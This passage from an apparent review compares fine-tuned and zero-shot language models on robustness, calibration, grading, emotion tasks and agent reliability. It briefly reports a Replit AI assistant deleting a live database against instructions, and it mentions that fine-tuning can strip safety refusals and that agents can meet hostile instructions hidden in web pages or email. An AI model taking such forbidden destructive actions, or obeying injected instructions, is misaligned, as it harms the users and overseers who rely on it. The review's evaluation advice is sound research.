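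Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A company therefore needs to measure discrimination on its own tasks before relying on these ratings. The company could also send a case to staff when repeated answers disagree, but this would miss any error that the model makes every time.

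### Fine-tuned small models and prompted large ones

A company that fine-tunes a model can fix weaknesses that other users have to work around, but it can also introduce new ones, as happened when researchers trained CLIP on ImageNet. Most of the evidence on language models comes from comparing fine-tuned models with prompted ones on unfamiliar data.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues used BOSS, their collection of familiar and shifted datasets, to compare larger prompted models with small models fine-tuned on each task's familiar dataset. The table gives some of their zero-shot scores for gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

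| Task | Dataset | Fine-tuned small model | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (familiar) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| | SemEval tweets | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| Inference | MNLI (familiar) | 89.4 | 68.8 |
| | ANLI | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (familiar) | 93.1 | 81.2 |
| | NewsQA | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| | SearchQA | 37.5 | 64.4 |

Fine-tuned models performed best on the familiar dataset for all five tasks. gpt-3.5-turbo performed best on eight of the 15 shifted datasets, including all three for sentiment, but on none of those for finding names in text. Yuan and colleagues concluded that large models with examples in the prompt should be the first choice for unfamiliar data.

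However, the comparison favours the large models because BOSS deliberately includes datasets that are hard for fine-tuned models. This lowered the fine-tuned models' scores but not necessarily those of gpt-3.5-turbo, which may also have seen some of the datasets in training.

They also found that as models improved on familiar data (MNLI), their accuracy on unfamiliar data (ANLI) first fell and then rose. A developer who watches only the familiar score could therefore stop training when the model does worse on unfamiliar text than it did earlier.

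Gupta and colleagues were more favourable to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets often used to study robustness. For 14 pairs of training and test sets, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the unfamiliar set. They argued that fine-tuned models of moderate size still work better for a specific task. Mistral-7B, prompted with examples, scored below 70% on natural language inference even on familiar data. But inference remained difficult for the fine-tuned models too. Their best score on ANLI's third round was 49.6%, more than 42 points below the same model's score on familiar data.

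Neither study separates the effect of fine-tuning from differences in model size or in the number of examples. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) controlled for both, using models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On difficult, unfamiliar datasets, fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt gave similar results, and the results of both methods varied a lot.

### Learning an invented language

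In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) replaced real text with strings of symbols, such as digits, generated by grammars they invented. No model could therefore have seen the strings before, and the researchers could control exactly how far the test language differed from the training language.

They taught these languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, either by fine-tuning on sample strings or by putting the same strings in the prompt. They then checked whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, as in the measure of discrimination above.

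With enough training strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Scores for in-context learning, with up to 32 strings in the prompt, varied much more between models, with averages ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. When both methods used the same number of strings, most models scored higher with fine-tuning, although a few did almost as well with in-context learning.

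Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar. On the changed languages, fine-tuning lost the advantage it had on familiar data but did no particular harm, since the two methods did about equally well. Both coped only with the language that differed by a single rule.

This result may not apply to ordinary language. When the researchers repeated the comparison with MNLI, fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar data as well. They suspect contamination and an unclear distinction between familiar and unfamiliar examples. The invented languages avoid both problems, but they have no meaning, so a model cannot use what it already knows about the world. The study also does not directly measure zero-shot use, because in-context learning relies on examples.

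### When the training data comes from somewhere else

Fine-tuning can clearly harm a model when a company has only loosely related training data. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) used data from a collection of 100,000 graded answers to train models to grade written answers from one to five in English, Spanish and Basque. One test set, RECON, was made in a similar way to this collection, while people graded the other, FLASK. The table shows the correlation between the correct grades and those given by two sizes of Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque, on the English versions of the test sets.

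| Model | RECON, as released | RECON, fine-tuned | FLASK, as released | FLASK, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |

Fine-tuning improved both models on RECON. On FLASK it helped the small model but made the large one worse, and the pattern was the same in Spanish and Basque. The released 70B model was the best of the four on FLASK in all three languages. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that without training data from the right source, using a large model zero-shot is better.

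The size of the drop in correlation is uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists the released 70B model's correlation on English FLASK as 0.524 instead of 0.594, which would roughly halve the drop. After fine-tuning, the large model's squared error, which also counts grades that are too high or too low overall, rose in English and Spanish but fell in Basque. One likely cause of the drop is that the large model gave more answers the top grade with each pass through the training data.

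In the emotion study, Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two existing emotion models, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each dataset and tested them on that dataset and the others. When fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset, tabularisai averaged 0.717, against 0.706 to 0.708 for the three leading zero-shot systems. The gap varies with the method of averaging across datasets, but the zero-shot systems trailed by 0 to 2.6 points under every method except one, which the researchers considered inappropriate.

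The result does not establish that zero-shot and fine-tuned models are equally good. The test sets were too small to rule out an average gap of four or five points, and results on individual datasets differed widely. The zero-shot systems led by 13 to 16 points on BRIGHTER, a German set with 1,388 training texts, and trailed by 17 to 22 on GoEmotions, which has 24,802. The amount of training data may explain the difference, but the datasets differ in other ways too. The researchers estimate that on a new dataset, Jev could plausibly score anywhere from 22 points below the fine-tuned model to 20 points above it.

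The zero-shot systems outscored the fine-tuned models that had trained on a different dataset, by about 15 points for tabularisai and 8 for XLM-EMO. The lead over XLM-EMO may not hold on new datasets. XLM-EMO scored 0.596 after training on a different dataset, slightly below its 0.616 as released. A company with labels from its own customers thus has a good reason to try fine-tuning, but one with only someone else's labels may be better off not fine-tuning.

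### Does the more robust model stay ahead?

The same data can help a developer decide whether to start from the model that did best as released. The table compares pairs of models on unfamiliar data, before and after both received the same or nearly the same fine-tuning. The last two rows use Stacey and colleagues' results for closed models. Leads are in points, except those for judging, which are differences in correlation.

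| Leading model as released | Other model | Task | Lead as released | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B | Latxa 8B | Judging, English | 0.293 | 0.047 |
| Latxa 70B | Latxa 8B | Judging, Spanish | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| Latxa 70B | Latxa 8B | Judging, Basque | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| XLM-EMO | tabularisai | Emotions | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Inference, hard sets | 12.1 | 6.3 |
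| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Inference, other sets | 3.8 | −1.8 |

The model that was ahead as released usually stayed ahead after fine-tuning, but its lead shrank by about half or more. The only reversal came where the original lead was smallest. The table covers only three pairs of models, each on one kind of task, and gives no margins of error for the leads. Still, a large lead in a zero-shot test seems a reasonable basis for choosing a starting model, whereas a small one is not. The size of the lead is a poor guide to how much better the fine-tuned version will be.

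Training on a dataset can erase a large gap between two models' scores on it. XLM-EMO led tabularisai by 11 points, but after both had trained on the dataset, tabularisai was slightly ahead, 0.694 to 0.690.

Developers can also train a model specifically for robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, 2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA to write summaries. During training, they compared each part of the output for a clean prompt with the matching part for an altered one, and penalised the parts whose meaning changed most. The models became more robust to typos, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases, and remained competitive on clean prompts. A zero-shot test of the original model could not have predicted this improvement. But when Yuan and colleagues tested five older robustness methods on BOSS, they found no significant overall improvement over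 ordinary fine-tuning.

### Small trained models and a limit on answers

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance on the tasks used in training. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two groups of puzzles, using a program that rewarded correct answers, and compared it with larger models tested zero-shot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new puzzles of the same kinds.

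| Model | Algorithmic puzzles | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, as released | 17.5 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 63.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 29.3 | 66.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, zero-shot | 53.7 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | 77.7 | 94.8 |

The trained model beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and a model from its own family with eight times as many parameters. However, every model had to finish within 1,024 tokens, which is very little for models that reason at length. In one example, the released Qwen3-4B worked out a correct way to measure water with three jugs, then kept checking it until it ran out of tokens without giving an answer. After training, it answered in time. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to be brief.

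The limit probably distorted the results for other models even more. GPT-5.5 scored between 0.8% and 8.6% on visual puzzles with four options, where guessing would score about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. A company that needs short, cheap answers can still rely on the comparison as it stands, but it is weak evidence of what the larger models could do with a higher limit.

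Luo and colleagues did not test whether the trained models performed well on altered or unfamiliar puzzles. A developer who replaces a large model with a small trained one because of these scores would still need to run a robustness test.

### Safeguards in modified versions

A safety test of released weights covers only those weights. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, so people may use versions that the original tester never saw. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Zubiaga and colleagues, found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the user does not intend it.

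A released model that refuses 99% of requests for dangerous instructions might refuse far fewer after a company fine-tunes it, even if the company trained it only to write better product descriptions. The company therefore has to repeat the safety test on its own version, which usually costs much less than preparing the training data because it requires only inference. To find out what an open model could do in other people's hands, a regulator or developer would have to fine-tune it in several ways, including deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards, and even then someone else might find a more effective way.

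### Long tasks with tools

Most tests in this field score a single answer to a single question. An agent may take dozens of steps, use other software and make irreversible changes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the true figure could be higher, but single-answer tests do not measure that ability.

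A plain error rate also doesn't measure how much damage each error does. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A plain error rate would count that deletion the same as a wrong label on a film review.

Their own tests used 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They measured how consistently an agent succeeded or failed on $T$ tasks as

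$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. They varied much more in their sensitivity to reworded instructions, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

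These results come from two benchmarks, one with very few tasks, and from a single agent program for each. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks. An agent that reads web pages or email could encounter hostile instructions there, so a company that plans to let it act unsupervised needs to test separately how it responds to them.
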